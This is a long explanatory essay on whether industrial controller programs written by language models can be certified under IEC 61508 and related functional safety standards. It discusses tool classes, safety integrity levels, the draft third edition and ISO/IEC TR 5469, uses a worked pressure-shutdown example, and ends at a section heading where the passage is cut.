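# Can industrial control code written by language models meet functional safety certification?

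## Safety functions, industrial controllers and what a certificate covers

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on automatic equipment acting correctly when something goes wrong. For example, a valve must shut on high pressure, and a saw must stop when someone lifts the guard. Most factories and process plants use programmable logic controllers (PLCs) for control. These are industrial computers that read sensors, run a program and drive valves and motors. International standards, chiefly IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), set out how engineers must specify, write, check and document the software of a safety function before anyone relies on it. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, years before language models could write usable programs. Models now write controller programs, and engineers disagree about whether these programs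 can meet the same standards and what evidence would show that they do.

### How a controller runs its program

A PLC runs its program repeatedly in a scan cycle, which *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), a paper on verifying controller programs, divides into five steps. The controller copies all its inputs into a block of memory, executes the program from beginning to end, writes the results to the valves and motors, handles communications, and starts again. Each cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. The steps vary by manufacturer. Rockwell Automation's *Execution rules* lists eight, including an exchange of variables with other controllers and a sleep until the next cycle is due.

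The controller copies its inputs only once per cycle, so the values the program uses stay fixed until the next cycle. If a pressure crosses its limit just after the copy, the program won't detect it until then. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) therefore treats a PLC program as a function applied repeatedly, with new inputs arriving at each cycle boundary and the program computing new outputs from them. This regularity makes it easier to prove properties of the program.

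A controller's scan cycle makes mistakes easy to miss. Statements run in order, so moving one line can change whether another uses a value from the current scan or the previous one. Some program blocks retain data between scans, and timers depend on how much time has passed. A test that sets the inputs once and checks the outputs once therefore shows little. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of PLC programs written by language models, concludes that a proper test must specify the sequence of inputs, the starting state, the passage of time and the scans at which the tester observes the program.

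Engineers write these programs in the languages of a separate standard, IEC 61131-3. The current edition (IEC, 2025) defines one textual language, Structured Text, which resembles Pascal, and two graphical ones, ladder diagram and function block diagram. Ladder diagram imitates the wiring of old relay cabinets. Each rung combines contacts, which stand for conditions, and ends in a coil, which stands for an output. An ordinary coil is on only while its rung's combined condition is true. A "set" coil switches on and stays on until a "reset" coil switches it off. Function block diagram shows the program as boxes joined by lines. A further notation, sequential function chart, organises a program into steps. The previous edition (IEC, 2013) also included a low-level textual language called Instruction List, which is why older texts count five languages.

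### What a safety function must do, and how reliably

A safety function is an automatic action that brings a machine or plant to a safe state when a hazard develops. The guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004) gives removing or reducing the hazard by design priority over adding a safety function. For example, a vessel strong enough for any pressure the pump can deliver may need no shutdown. Where a hazard remains, engineers write two kinds of requirement, which IEC (2005) illustrates with a rotating blade behind a cover. The first specifies what the function must do, which in this example is to keep the blade from running while the cover is open. The second specifies how likely the function must be to work when needed.

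A small example from a process plant will serve for the rest of the argument. A pump feeds a vessel through a valve, and three pressure transmitters (sensors that send their reading as an electrical signal) watch the vessel. The requirement reads:

> When at least two of the three pressure transmitters read above 16 bar, close the feed valve. Keep it closed until an operator presses reset and fewer than two transmitters read high. A faulty transmitter counts as high.

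Engineers use a two-out-of-three vote so that one transmitter stuck low cannot keep the valve open and one stuck high cannot shut the plant down. The last sentence of the requirement covers faults the controller has detected. With one detected fault, a single high reading from a working transmitter closes the valve. With two, the valve closes at any pressure and stays closed until someone repairs one of the transmitters. The middle sentence requires the program to store, from one scan to the next, whether it has closed the valve, because the same three readings can require an open valve before a trip and a closed one after it.

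For the second kind of requirement, IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest, and two versions of the scale. A function that acts at most about once a year, like the feed valve, has a limit on the average probability that it fails when called on. A function that acts often or all the time, like the light curtain on a press, has a limit on dangerous failures per hour. *Towards Automatic Generation of Fail-Safe PLC Code Compliant with Functional Safety Standards* (Germinario, Fernández and Blanco, 2023), a paper from the particle physics laboratory CERN, gives the bands as follows.

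| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 times |

If the feed valve's function has to meet SIL 2, it may fail at most once in a hundred demands. At the strictest end of the scale, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one dangerous failure in roughly 114,000 years. The 2025 committee draft of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, gives 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest targets for a single system, on the ground that they represent what relatively complex systems can achieve at present (IEC, 2025).

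### Random and systematic failure

Figures like these suit hardware. A membrane tires, a relay contact welds shut. Nobody can predict the day, but records of many such parts give a rate, and engineers can calculate with rates. Suppose each transmitter has a probability *p* of reading falsely low, unnoticed, at the moment the pressure rises. If the three fail independently, the vote fails when two or all three of them do, which has the probability

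3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

or about 3*p*² when *p* is small. At *p* = 0.01 that comes to 0.0003, some thirty times better than one transmitter alone. (Three transmitters behind one blocked pipe do not fail independently, and engineers have to allow for that separately.) These are random failures.

Now suppose that the transmitters' signal spans 0 to 25 bar, but the programmer takes it for 0 to 20. The program waits for 80% of full signal, because 16 is 80% of 20, but the transmitters reach that level only at 20 bar. At 18 bar the valve stays open every time. The vote does not help, since all three readings pass through the same wrong comparison, and a second controller running a copy of the program would repeat the error. This is a systematic failure, which results from a mistake in specification, design or code and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. By the definition in the technical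 report ISO/TR 12489, which the IADC Lexicon reproduces under *Random Failure*, such a failure has a probability of 1 once its conditions are met. Software does not wear out, so every failure of a program is systematic.

The SIL bands are probabilities of failure, but the draft of IEC 61508-3 states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". IEC therefore allows developers who have met all the requirements of the standard to claim that the function reaches its target. Nobody measures whether the program in the feed valve's controller fails less than once in a hundred demands. The calculation covers the hardware, and for the program the engineers present evidence that they specified, wrote, reviewed and tested it by the prescribed methods.

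That evidence establishes an element's systematic capability (SC), a grade from 1 to 4 for the confidence that the element is free enough of systematic faults for its job. SC applies to a single element of a safety function, and an element with SC 2 ordinarily limits the whole function to SIL 2, however good the hardware figures are. Higher grades require more demanding methods. According to IEC, the requirements against systematic faults are based on "experience and judgement" gained in industry. For application programs, that experience comes overwhelmingly from code that people wrote, and much of the later disagreement is about whether it also applies to code written by language models.

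### What makes a safety PLC different

A safety PLC is a PLC whose hardware, firmware and programming software a certification body has approved for running safety functions. Firmware is the manufacturer's built-in software, while the application program is what engineers write for a particular plant. A safety PLC detects its own failures, but it does not necessarily fail less often. Germinario and colleagues compare two closely related Siemens models and find a mean time between failures of 27.7 years for the ordinary controller and 24.5 years for the safety version, which has more parts that can fail.

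The usual measure is the safe failure fraction: the share of all failures that are either harmless or detected by the controller itself,

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU),

where λ_S is the rate of safe failures, λ_DD of dangerous failures that the controller detects and λ_DU of dangerous ones that it misses. For safety PLCs the CERN paper gives a fraction of at least 99%. One failure in 24.5 years is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the undetected dangerous failures come to at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which falls in the SIL 3 band. This is only a rough bound, but it shows where the benefit comes from. Detection needs a consequence, too. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes an early design in which the self-checks operate a second switch that cuts the output when the first one fails to. The same design could not withstand a failed input card, so the level of protection depended on which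 faults the checks covered.

Safety PLCs are also programmed differently, generally in a limited variability language, in which engineers build the application from predefined functions. Joey Stubbs, in Control Design's *Which IEC 61131-3 languages are best for programmable safety controllers?*, explains that these controllers usually allow simple logic, set and reset, and basic timers and counters, but not floating-point arithmetic. Ladder and function block diagrams dominate, and Structured Text is less common. On such a controller, the 16 bar in the example would be a scaled whole number, and the mistake about the transmitter's span could enter through the scaling.

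A safety PLC's self-checking would not catch that mistake. Its internal measures cover the hardware, operating system and firmware, but Germinario and colleagues point out that they do not cover the user's application program.

### The family of standards

IEC 61508 is a generic standard from which committees have derived standards for particular industries. Process plants such as refineries and chemical works use IEC 61511, which covers the feed valve. The set that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition of part 1 with a 2017 amendment. That part has a separate clause for application programs, which requires a limited variability language or an even more restricted one; a programmer who needs a general-purpose language has to follow IEC 61508-3 instead. Machinery has two standards. IEC 62061 uses SILs, while ISO 13849-1, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO),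 grades functions by "performance levels" from a to e. In the March 2026 version of IEC 62061, IEC (2026) notes that the two use different methods to reach the same risk reduction. Both are meant for functions that act often or continuously, and ISO (2023) explicitly excludes low-demand functions from ISO 13849-1. IEC 62061 leaves the design of complex programmable electronics to IEC 61508, so IEC 61508 applies to a safety PLC on a packaging machine as well as to one in a refinery.

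Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508-3, part of the parent standard, closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists the edition as "in development". The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The changes include a sharper separation of required SIL from achieved systematic capability and new requirements for development tools. Until the new edition is published, assessors work with the 2010 edition.

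### Two things people call certification

People use the word "certified" for two separate judgements. Makers of safety PLCs advertise the controllers as "certified to SIL 3", while plant owners speak of getting a whole shutdown system "certified".

The first concerns a product. A manufacturer submits a controller or a transmitter, with its design records, to a certification body such as TÜV SÜD, which issues a certificate. The IEC writes the standards but does not attest conformity to them. A manufacturer may also certify its own product without an outside body, according to *Certification*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Even a sound certificate only makes the product eligible for use in, for example, a SIL 3 function. Intertek (2026), itself a certification body, says a certificate must name the function, the SIL and the conditions of use, and calls anything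 less potentially misleading.

The second judgement concerns one plant. An assessor, who may be an individual, a department or an outside organisation depending on the stakes, examines the complete safety function from sensor to valve, including the application program, and judges whether the engineers have met the requirements. IEC 61508 requires this independent assessment. The 61508 Association's *FS Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2023) recommends also assessing the individual elements separately from the integrated system. The association's *The 61508 Salesperson Hymn sheet* (2023) warns people who sell the equipment that buying a SIL-certified PLC and connecting every loop to it is not enough.

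The distinction matters for generated code, meaning application program text written wholly or partly by a language model. The program that closes the feed valve exists in only one plant and normally gets no certificate of its own. It passes if an assessor accepts the evidence for it. The safety PLC's certificate adds to that evidence only the assurance that the controller will execute the program as written. A manufacturer could also use a language model to write product software, such as firmware or a block for a certified library. IEC 61508-3 applies to both kinds of software, whereas ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) has separate clauses for embedded and application software. For most plants, though, the practical question is whether an assessor will accept the application program.

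### Three uses of a language model

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can write a program from a request in plain language. It normally chooses each piece of text by sampling from probabilities, so the same request can produce different programs. An agent is a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools, with or without a person approving each step. For example, it might run a compiler, read the error messages and try again, or change a setting on a running plant.

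The least contentious use of a language model is to write ordinary control code, such as the program that keeps the vessel near 12 bar in normal operation. That program is not a safety function, and if it runs on separate equipment, its faults cannot stop the feed valve from closing. They can still cause the valve to be needed more often. The rate of overpressure is roughly the rate at which the pressure reaches the limit multiplied by the probability that the safety function then fails. If the control program lets the pressure reach 16 bar once in ten years and the shutdown fails once in 500 demands, the vessel is overpressured about once in 5,000 years. With the same safety function, a control program that lets the pressure reach 16 bar every year leads to overpressure about once in 500 years.

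A model can also write the safety function's program, for example by turning the three sentences about the feed valve into a ladder diagram. For most safety PLCs this was hardly practical until recently. Germinario and colleagues reported in 2023 that most brands did not allow engineers to import a safety program from an outside tool, and that Siemens had only just opened its programming software to such files. The finished program is fixed text, so people can read it, test it and try to prove things about it before it runs in the plant, even if an agent wrote it over many rounds of its own testing. The model does not run in the plant, but it is still subject to scrutiny because the draft scope of IEC 61508-3 covers software used to develop a safety-related system as well as software that forms part of one. The level of scrutiny depends on the model's tool class.

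The remaining use is to let a model act on the process at run time. An agent might monitor the plant's data and adjust the feed rate. It would then have the same role as the ordinary control program or a human operator, and its mistakes would create demands on the safety function. If closing the feed valve were left to the agent, the model would be part of the safety function. An assessor could no longer sign off by checking a finished program against the requirement, because the agent's response would be generated only as the pressure rose.

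## How the standards judge software tools, and where a language model fits

An engineer who has a language model write the feed valve's program is using software to develop a safety-related system. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has rules for this in part 3, clause 7.4.4, which covers off-line support tools. These are software tools, such as compilers, editors and test programs, that engineers use in development and that cannot act on the safety system while it runs. If a language model is a tool of this kind, the engineer must give the assessor evidence about the model as well as the program. If it is more like a colleague who drafts the program, the evidence concerns the program and the people who checked it.

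### Three classes of tool

The clause sorts tools by how a mistake in the tool could affect the finished program. EL-Sayed (2024) lists the classes with examples in *IEC 61508*, a slide presentation from the certification company UL Solutions.

| Class | What the tool can do to the program | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output cannot contribute to the executable code, even indirectly | Text editor; requirements or design tool that does not generate code; configuration control tool |
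| T2 | It tests or checks the design or code, so an error can hide a defect but cannot create one | Test harness generator; test coverage tool; static analysis tool |
| T3 | Its output contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code, so an error can create a defect | Optimising compiler |

The text editor is in T1 even though everything an engineer types in it ends up in the program, presumably because the content comes from the engineer. A design tool belongs in T1 only if it has "no automatic code generation capabilities". A model that turns three sentences into a ladder diagram generates code, which points to T3. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) likewise puts model-based code generation in the strictest category, because the code might be buggy. That reason is slightly off. The class depends on where an error could end up, not on how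 often errors occur, so even a very good compiler is in T3.

The same model can fall into any of the three classes, depending on its job. When it reviews a ladder diagram or writes test cases, it can miss a defect but cannot put one into the program, so it is a T2 tool. When it only drafts the requirement, it is a T1 tool. EL-Sayed considers this a deficiency in the standard, because nobody has to qualify a T1 tool, analyse its risks or guard against its errors, even if those errors affect safety. Suppose a model edits the feed valve's requirement and drops the sentence about faulty transmitters. A programmer could implement the shortened text correctly and pass every test based on it, and clause 7.4.4 would not have required any evidence about the model.

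### What a T3 tool needs

Engineers have to justify their choice of a T3 tool. The tool needs a specification or manual that defines its behaviour, and they need evidence that it conforms to that document. Without that evidence, they must have effective measures against failures of the finished system caused by faults in the tool. They also have to record the tool in the configuration baseline (the frozen set of files and versions behind a release) and qualify each new version. A compiler maker can supply most of what they need, but engineers have trouble at nearly every step with a hosted model, which runs on its supplier's computers and changes when the supplier updates it.

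The specification is the hardest part. The definition of a programming language fixes what each program means, so a tester can tell whether a compiler has translated it correctly. A language model's documentation describes settings, limits and known weaknesses, but it does not define the correct answer to "write the shutdown logic for this valve", so nobody can show that the model conforms to a specification. Engineers could narrow the task enough to specify it, for example by using a table of causes and effects in a fixed format as the input and limiting the output to six named blocks. But the more exactly they specify the translation, the easier it is to write an ordinary program that does it the same way every time.

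EL-Sayed lists validation and a history of successful use among the kinds of evidence for a tool. Validation is awkward because a model samples its output, so a correct answer to a test request today does not guarantee a correct one tomorrow. Testers can repeat the request, and the cost of doing so is easy to work out. If the model writes a faulty program with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts all succeed with probability

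(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that the chance of an incorrect program is below 1 in 100, testers need about 300 correct programs in a row. For 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000. Someone has to judge each program by other means, and the result holds only for requests similar to those in the test.

For software already in service, EL-Sayed calculates confidence from its history of use. After *t* hours without failure, the confidence is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the mean time to failure that the developer wants to claim. EL-Sayed uses a *T* of a million hours for SIL 1, so 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours and 99% about 4.6 million. SIL 2 takes ten times as long. Tools can need much less evidence. In EL-Sayed's worked example for a SIL 2 product, the compiler is justified on the grounds that the industry regards it highly and the developers have used it successfully on many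 projects. A popular language model might pass such a lenient test, but the result would apply only to the version that earned the reputation.

Changes in model version pose a separate problem. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes qualification as lengthy and expensive, and asks regulators to look into lighter procedures for fine-tuned versions of a model. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS GUIDE 508 SW IEC61508 3 Software TOES v3.3* (2023), places under configuration control every tool and development environment that creates, tests or otherwise acts on the safety software. The team must also be able to rebuild earlier baselines. The supplier of a hosted model holds the only copy and may withdraw it. A plant could instead run a model on its own computers, which *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems*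 recommends for secure code generation in industry. The version then stays fixed for as long as the plant keeps the files.

The team stores the finished ladder diagram and compiles it with the safety PLC's own programming software, so rebuilding the program doesn't require running the model again. But if the team treats the written request as the source and regenerates the program after every edit, a small change to the sentence about the reset button could also change the voting block, and the engineers would have to check everything again.

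Most hosted models are left with the fallback for tools without evidence of conformity, which is to apply "effective measures". On a broad reading, any check that catches a fault before the program reaches the plant is enough, including review, testing and proof. But the text refers to controlling failures of the executable system, and IEC 61508 generally separates avoiding faults during development from controlling failures in operation. A strict assessor could therefore ask for a safeguard that still works when the program is wrong, such as a pressure switch wired straight to the feed valve.

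### Tool or author?

Most of these difficulties disappear if the engineer is treated as the code's author. On this rival reading, a competent engineer asks the model for a draft, reads it, corrects it and adopts it. The model contributes as a textbook, an old project or a junior colleague might, so, like them, it does not need to be qualified under clause 7.4.4.

IEC 61508 sets requirements for the people who write software. According to the 61508 Association, an assessor should find evidence that the software developer has reviewed the safety requirements, understands their notation and agrees with the assigned SIL. The reviewers' names should match those of the people who design and write the source code. A language model cannot sensibly fill that role, so on this reading the author has to be the person who adopts the model's draft. That person must be able to explain the program's logic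 to the assessor, because signing the draft is not enough to become its author.

For the feed valve, this reading has some support from practice. An assessor can judge a program in a limited variability language under IEC 61511 alone. The 61508 Association's guide has no assessment requirements of its own for such applications and notes that suitable training and competence may be enough.

The definition of T3, however, covers any tool whose output contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code, with no exception for output that a person reads first. The T1 examples also depend on what the tool can do, regardless of what its user does afterwards. A model that writes ladder logic is therefore a T3 tool under the text of the 2010 edition, even when an engineer carefully checks every rung.

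That conclusion matters less than it seems to, because the engineer's careful reading can still count as one of the measures that make up for missing evidence about the tool. Under either interpretation, the safety case depends mainly on checks of the finished program, but the engineer has to show more about those checks if the model is a T3 tool. If the engineer is simply the author, the ordinary review and testing for that SIL are enough. If the model is a T3 tool, the engineer also has to consider how this model goes wrong, show that the checks catch those errors, and record which version produced the draft. The extra work seems justified because reviewers learned their habits on code written by people, and how well those habits catch a model's mistakes needs to be measured.

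A further route in IEC 61508 is worth comparing, because it admits code that somebody developed without following the standard. It applies to pre-existing software elements that have too little operating history to count as proven in use. The 61508 Association's guide asks for these things:

- a complete requirements specification, as rigorous as for any safety element of the same systematic capability, and a precise design specification
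- reviews and tests that cover all parts of the code
- proof that any functions the plant does not need cannot interfere
- identification of all credible failure mechanisms, with measures against them

None of this depends on who or what wrote the code. However, a program that a model has just written for one plant is hardly "pre-existing", so an assessor could refuse the label. The list is still a useful guide to the evidence that IEC 61508 expects when the development process offers little assurance.

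### How cars and aircraft handle the same problem

In the car and aircraft industries, how much qualification a tool needs depends on how people use its output. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, developers rate a tool's impact, meaning whether a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to reveal one. They also rate the chance that someone would prevent or detect that error. The two ratings determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3, and a tool at level 1 needs no qualification. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) applies the procedure to a verification tool. The tool needs qualification if its failures could affect safety and the process does not detect them systematically and comprehensively. For this tool, the developers used a set of validation tests.

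EL-Sayed names two other ways to qualify a tool under ISO 26262: evaluating the maker's development process, and using a tool developed to a safety standard. Both depend on the maker, so an engineer who rents access to a hosted model can do little about either.

Aviation has the clearest rule. DO-178C covers airborne software, and its companion DO-330 covers tool qualification. A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), developers can either check a tool's output by hand or use a qualified tool. The paper also states that the tool's user is fully responsible for the qualification, which is tied to one specific application.

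Developers on an aircraft project can thus treat an unqualified code generator roughly as they would a programmer, checking its code as they would anyone's. Under the tool rule alone, they could treat a language model the same way, without writing a specification for the model. They would save the time spent writing the code but none of the time spent verifying it.

### The third edition and its Annex H

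The next edition of IEC 61508-3 takes a similar approach. Its new requirements for off-line support tools are in Annex H, which is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must meet them (IEC, 2026). In the committee draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), the annex has headings for planning a tool's use, classifying the tool "in the usage context", user documentation, integration, configuration management and operation. Others cover the tool's own development, its usage history and the handling of known problems. The annex treats custom tools separately from commercial off-the-shelf ones, and a hosted model would be off-the-shelf.

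EL-Sayed's slides show how the classification worked in November 2024. They are older than the committee draft of February 2025, so individual values may have changed, but the draft's table headings use the same abbreviations. The scheme starts with a tool impact class (TIC):

- TIC3: the tool transforms or generates something automatically and can introduce errors into a safety function.
- TIC2: the tool looks for errors and can fail to find them.
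- TIC1: the tool's errors have negligible impact compared with human errors, so it needs no qualification.

The next rating (TD) is for detection. At TD1 the user detects the tool's errors on its direct input or output, and at TD2 on data derived from them. TD3 applies when the user has neither kind of check. A grid combines these ratings with a functional safety impact (FSI) from 1 to 4, which appears to follow the SIL, and gives the minimum level of "tool usage confidence" (TUS). A model that writes code would be in TIC3, for which EL-Sayed shows these levels:

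| Functional safety impact | TD1: errors detected on direct output | TD2: errors detected on derived data | TD3: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If the feed valve's function has an impact of 2, the model needs no confidence level when the engineers catch its errors by examining the ladder diagram, level 1 when they rely on tests of the compiled program, and level 2 when they do neither.

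Each higher level calls for more evidence. At level 1, EL-Sayed's version highly recommends a usage plan and user documentation. Level 2 adds assessment of the tool where the team uses it, configuration management, usage history and a system for dealing with known problems. A supplier of hosted models could plausibly help its customers with all of that. Level 3 adds the tool's own specification and its verification, which brings back the problem of defining a correct answer.

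Engineers would therefore have a strong reason to claim TD1, but the claim is harder to support for a model than for a compiler. TD1 covers "the errors that the tool can introduce", and a model can misinterpret the requirement as well as mistranslate it. For example, a reviewer could find the mistake about the transmitters' span in the ladder diagram only if they knew the real span and thought to check the diagram against it.

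The committee draft of the new edition covers artificial intelligence only through references in its scope clause to outside guidance. That clause extends the standard to software algorithms of "software technology class" I and, in a second item, classes II and III. BSI, the British standards body, published the draft scope with notes that connect these classes to artificial intelligence and refer readers to ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. As drafted, the standard does not exclude a system because it contains AI, but the scope clause gives no method for qualifying an AI tool. According to IEC, Part 1 of the new edition also has more detailed requirements on people's competence, which would matter to anyone who relies on an engineer to adopt code drafted by a model.

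IEC registered the final text of part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026. The edition was still unpublished just after the November vote, so Annex H shows how the rules are set to change but is not binding for now.

### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. India has adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report first notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It then gives an example of a two-axis classification. One axis is the usage level, which depends on where the AI is and what it can affect. The right-hand column applies the levels to the feed valve.

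| Level | Where the AI is | Example at the feed valve |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automated decisions for the function | An agent decides when to close the valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, without such decisions | A model diagnoses faulty transmitters |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model writes the shutdown program |
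| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | A model writes a display that advises the operator |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | An agent adjusts the feed rate and so changes how often the valve must close |
| D | Outside it, and segregated so that it has no effect | A model writes shift reports on a separate computer |

The other axis is the technology class. AI belongs in class I if developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards. It belongs in class II if those standards do not fully cover it, but people can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It belongs in class III if nobody can yet identify such requirements and methods.

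A grid then combines class and usage level. For class I, engineers can apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards at every level. At level D, those concepts are enough for every class. For class II at levels A1 to C, engineers need an "appropriate set of requirements" built from those concepts and further measures such as extra verification. For class III at the same levels, the grid records that no adequate methods were known when the report came out. Levels A1 to C also allow only AI that has finished learning before use, while AI at level D may keep learning. A hosted model with fixed weights meets this learning condition for levels A1 to C until the supplier replaces it.

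The program for the feed valve closes the valve without human approval, which puts the model that wrote it at B1. The wording supports B1, because it refers to automated decision-making by the function that engineers developed with AI. Someone could argue that B2 fits better, because the finished program contains no AI and so no AI decides anything. The choice makes little difference, because the grid has the same entries for both levels, although the detailed requirements behind them could differ.

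The class matters much more, and there is an argument for each of the three. Class I could fit because the plant receives only a ladder diagram, which existing standards cover completely, although the classes in TR 5469 rate the AI technology, which at level B is the model. TR 5469 also splits a neural network into layers. The C++ libraries underneath may be class I, while deep learning models are more likely to be class II or III. Class III could fit because nobody can specify what a general-purpose model should do or show that it will do it.

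Class II seems the best fit for a narrow task such as the feed valve. Its definition accepts complementary verification and validation, and engineers can apply both to the finished code before it controls anything. They cannot do this with a network that makes decisions while the plant runs. Class II fits less well as the task grows. If a model designs an entire shutdown system from a loose description, reviewers have no reliable standard to check the design against, which is close to the situation class III describes.

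### The specification still in preparation

A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is turning TR 5469 into a firmer document, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to an early proposal published by BSI, the specification is needed because the general functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. Part 1 contains requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes part 1 as a companion to the applicable functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for part 2, lists SC 65A, the committee responsible for IEC 61508, as one of the two committees behind the joint group.

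The scope covers the use of AI to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions, whereas TR 5469 mentions only design and development. Adding verification extends the scope to a model that reviews a program or writes its tests. Such a model would be a T2 tool under clause 7.4.4.

Progress has been slow. ISO/IEC registered part 1 as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed only in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A committee draft is an early stage. If the new edition of IEC 61508 keeps its reference to TS 22440 and appears on schedule, at least part of that guidance may still be unfinished.

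## The view that generated code cannot be certified under the present standards

The tool rules let engineers use a model's program if their own checks are good enough. Some safety specialists doubt that this produces a certifiable system, because the standards require far more than a correct program. The bluntest is Peter Ladkin, a professor and consultant in Bielefeld who has worked on standards committees. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to the System Safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) asks whether code "developed" by a language model can satisfy IEC 61508 or its counterparts for cars and aircraft, and writes that "the quick answer is 'no'." IEC 61508-3 has over 50 documentation requirements for conforming code. Ladkin writes that a model might hallucinate that it had fulfilled them all, but no human would take such a claim seriously.

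Ladkin was answering the engineer Les Chambers, who had called the replacement of conventional code by language models "inexorable". Much of their exchange concerned neural networks that run inside a vehicle, which Ladkin treats separately. Ladkin's answer for generated code is "no" because of the missing documents. Ladkin also knows of no provision in the standards for code from a language model. This second point is weaker, because the 2010 edition could hardly have mentioned such code and a standard need not name every way of meeting its requirements.

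Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, reach a similar conclusion about a narrower practice. They write that accepting a model's code with minimal review "offers no path to certification" under IEC 61508, because language models give no formal guarantee of correctness. They propose formally verifying the code instead, whereas Ladkin's quick answer makes no exception for formally verified code.

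Chambers did not dispute that the documents would be missing. In a reply in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), Chambers predicted that requirements specifications, test plans, traceability analyses and safety cases will fall out of use, and that people will have to certify the models, perhaps by the diversity of their training data and their hours in a simulator without anomalies. A year later, after building a data acquisition program with Claude, Chambers expected engineers to stop reading generated code altogether (*N-version programming moves the goal posts*, 2026). Chambers may be right about where engineering is going, but an assessor who receives the feed valve's program today still has to apply the 2010 edition.

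### Why the documents matter so much

Nobody can measure a program's failure probability, so the claim that the feed valve's program is good enough for SIL 2 depends on the record of how people developed it. Without that record, the claim has no support even if the ladder diagram is perfect, because the assessor cannot know that it is.

Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* makes the requirement more concrete by listing 16 "desirable" properties from IEC 61508-3. Developers achieve these by following the life cycle rather than building them in one by one. Over 200 requirements in the life cycle contribute to the properties, and the evidence accumulates as developers follow it. The questions on the right apply the properties to the feed valve.

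| Properties | What an assessor might ask |
|---|---|
| Completeness; correctness; freedom from faults; freedom from ambiguity | Is there a rung and a test for every sentence of the requirement, including the one about faulty transmitters? |
| Simplicity and understandability; predictability; timeliness | Can a maintenance engineer follow the vote, and does the valve always close soon enough? |
| Freedom from interference; fault tolerance; freedom from common cause faults | Can another part of the program overwrite the stored trip? |
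| Can be verified and validated; can be safely modified; can be assessed as compliant | If the limit changes to 15 bar, can engineers find everything that the change affects? |
| Repeatability; defined configuration; traceable closure of issues | Which version did the testers test, and what happened to each fault they found? |

Engineers could answer some of these questions from the finished program, whoever wrote it. But the properties also apply to each phase of the work, and their meaning changes with the phase. In Analog Devices' example, completeness of the safety requirements means that the specification covers every safety need from earlier phases, while completeness of module testing means that the tests cover every requirement in the design specification. A model that goes straight from three sentences to a ladder diagram produces no design specification, so testers cannot show that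 their tests are complete. Analog Devices leaves open whether developers can still produce the evidence when AI writes the software.

One weakness of the process argument is that Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, find little hard evidence that the recommended practices work. They call it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagree about what a developer may claim after following the practices for a given SIL. If nobody has shown that these practices achieve the target for code written by people, it seems odd to reject a model's code because it wasn't developed with them.

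Someone who shares Ladkin's view can answer with an older paper by the same two researchers, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They explain that past success supports a new product only if it belongs to the same population as the old ones. They name the application, the developing organisation, the methods and the tools as obvious factors of similarity, and note that nobody can measure how similar two products are. Replacing the programmer with a model changes at least one of those factors. The experience behind the standard was already weak evidence for ordinary code and is weaker still for generated code. I expect that gap to narrow as engineers collect records of generated programs in service, so this is a reason to refuse the claim now, but a poor reason to refuse it permanently.

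### Testing as a substitute

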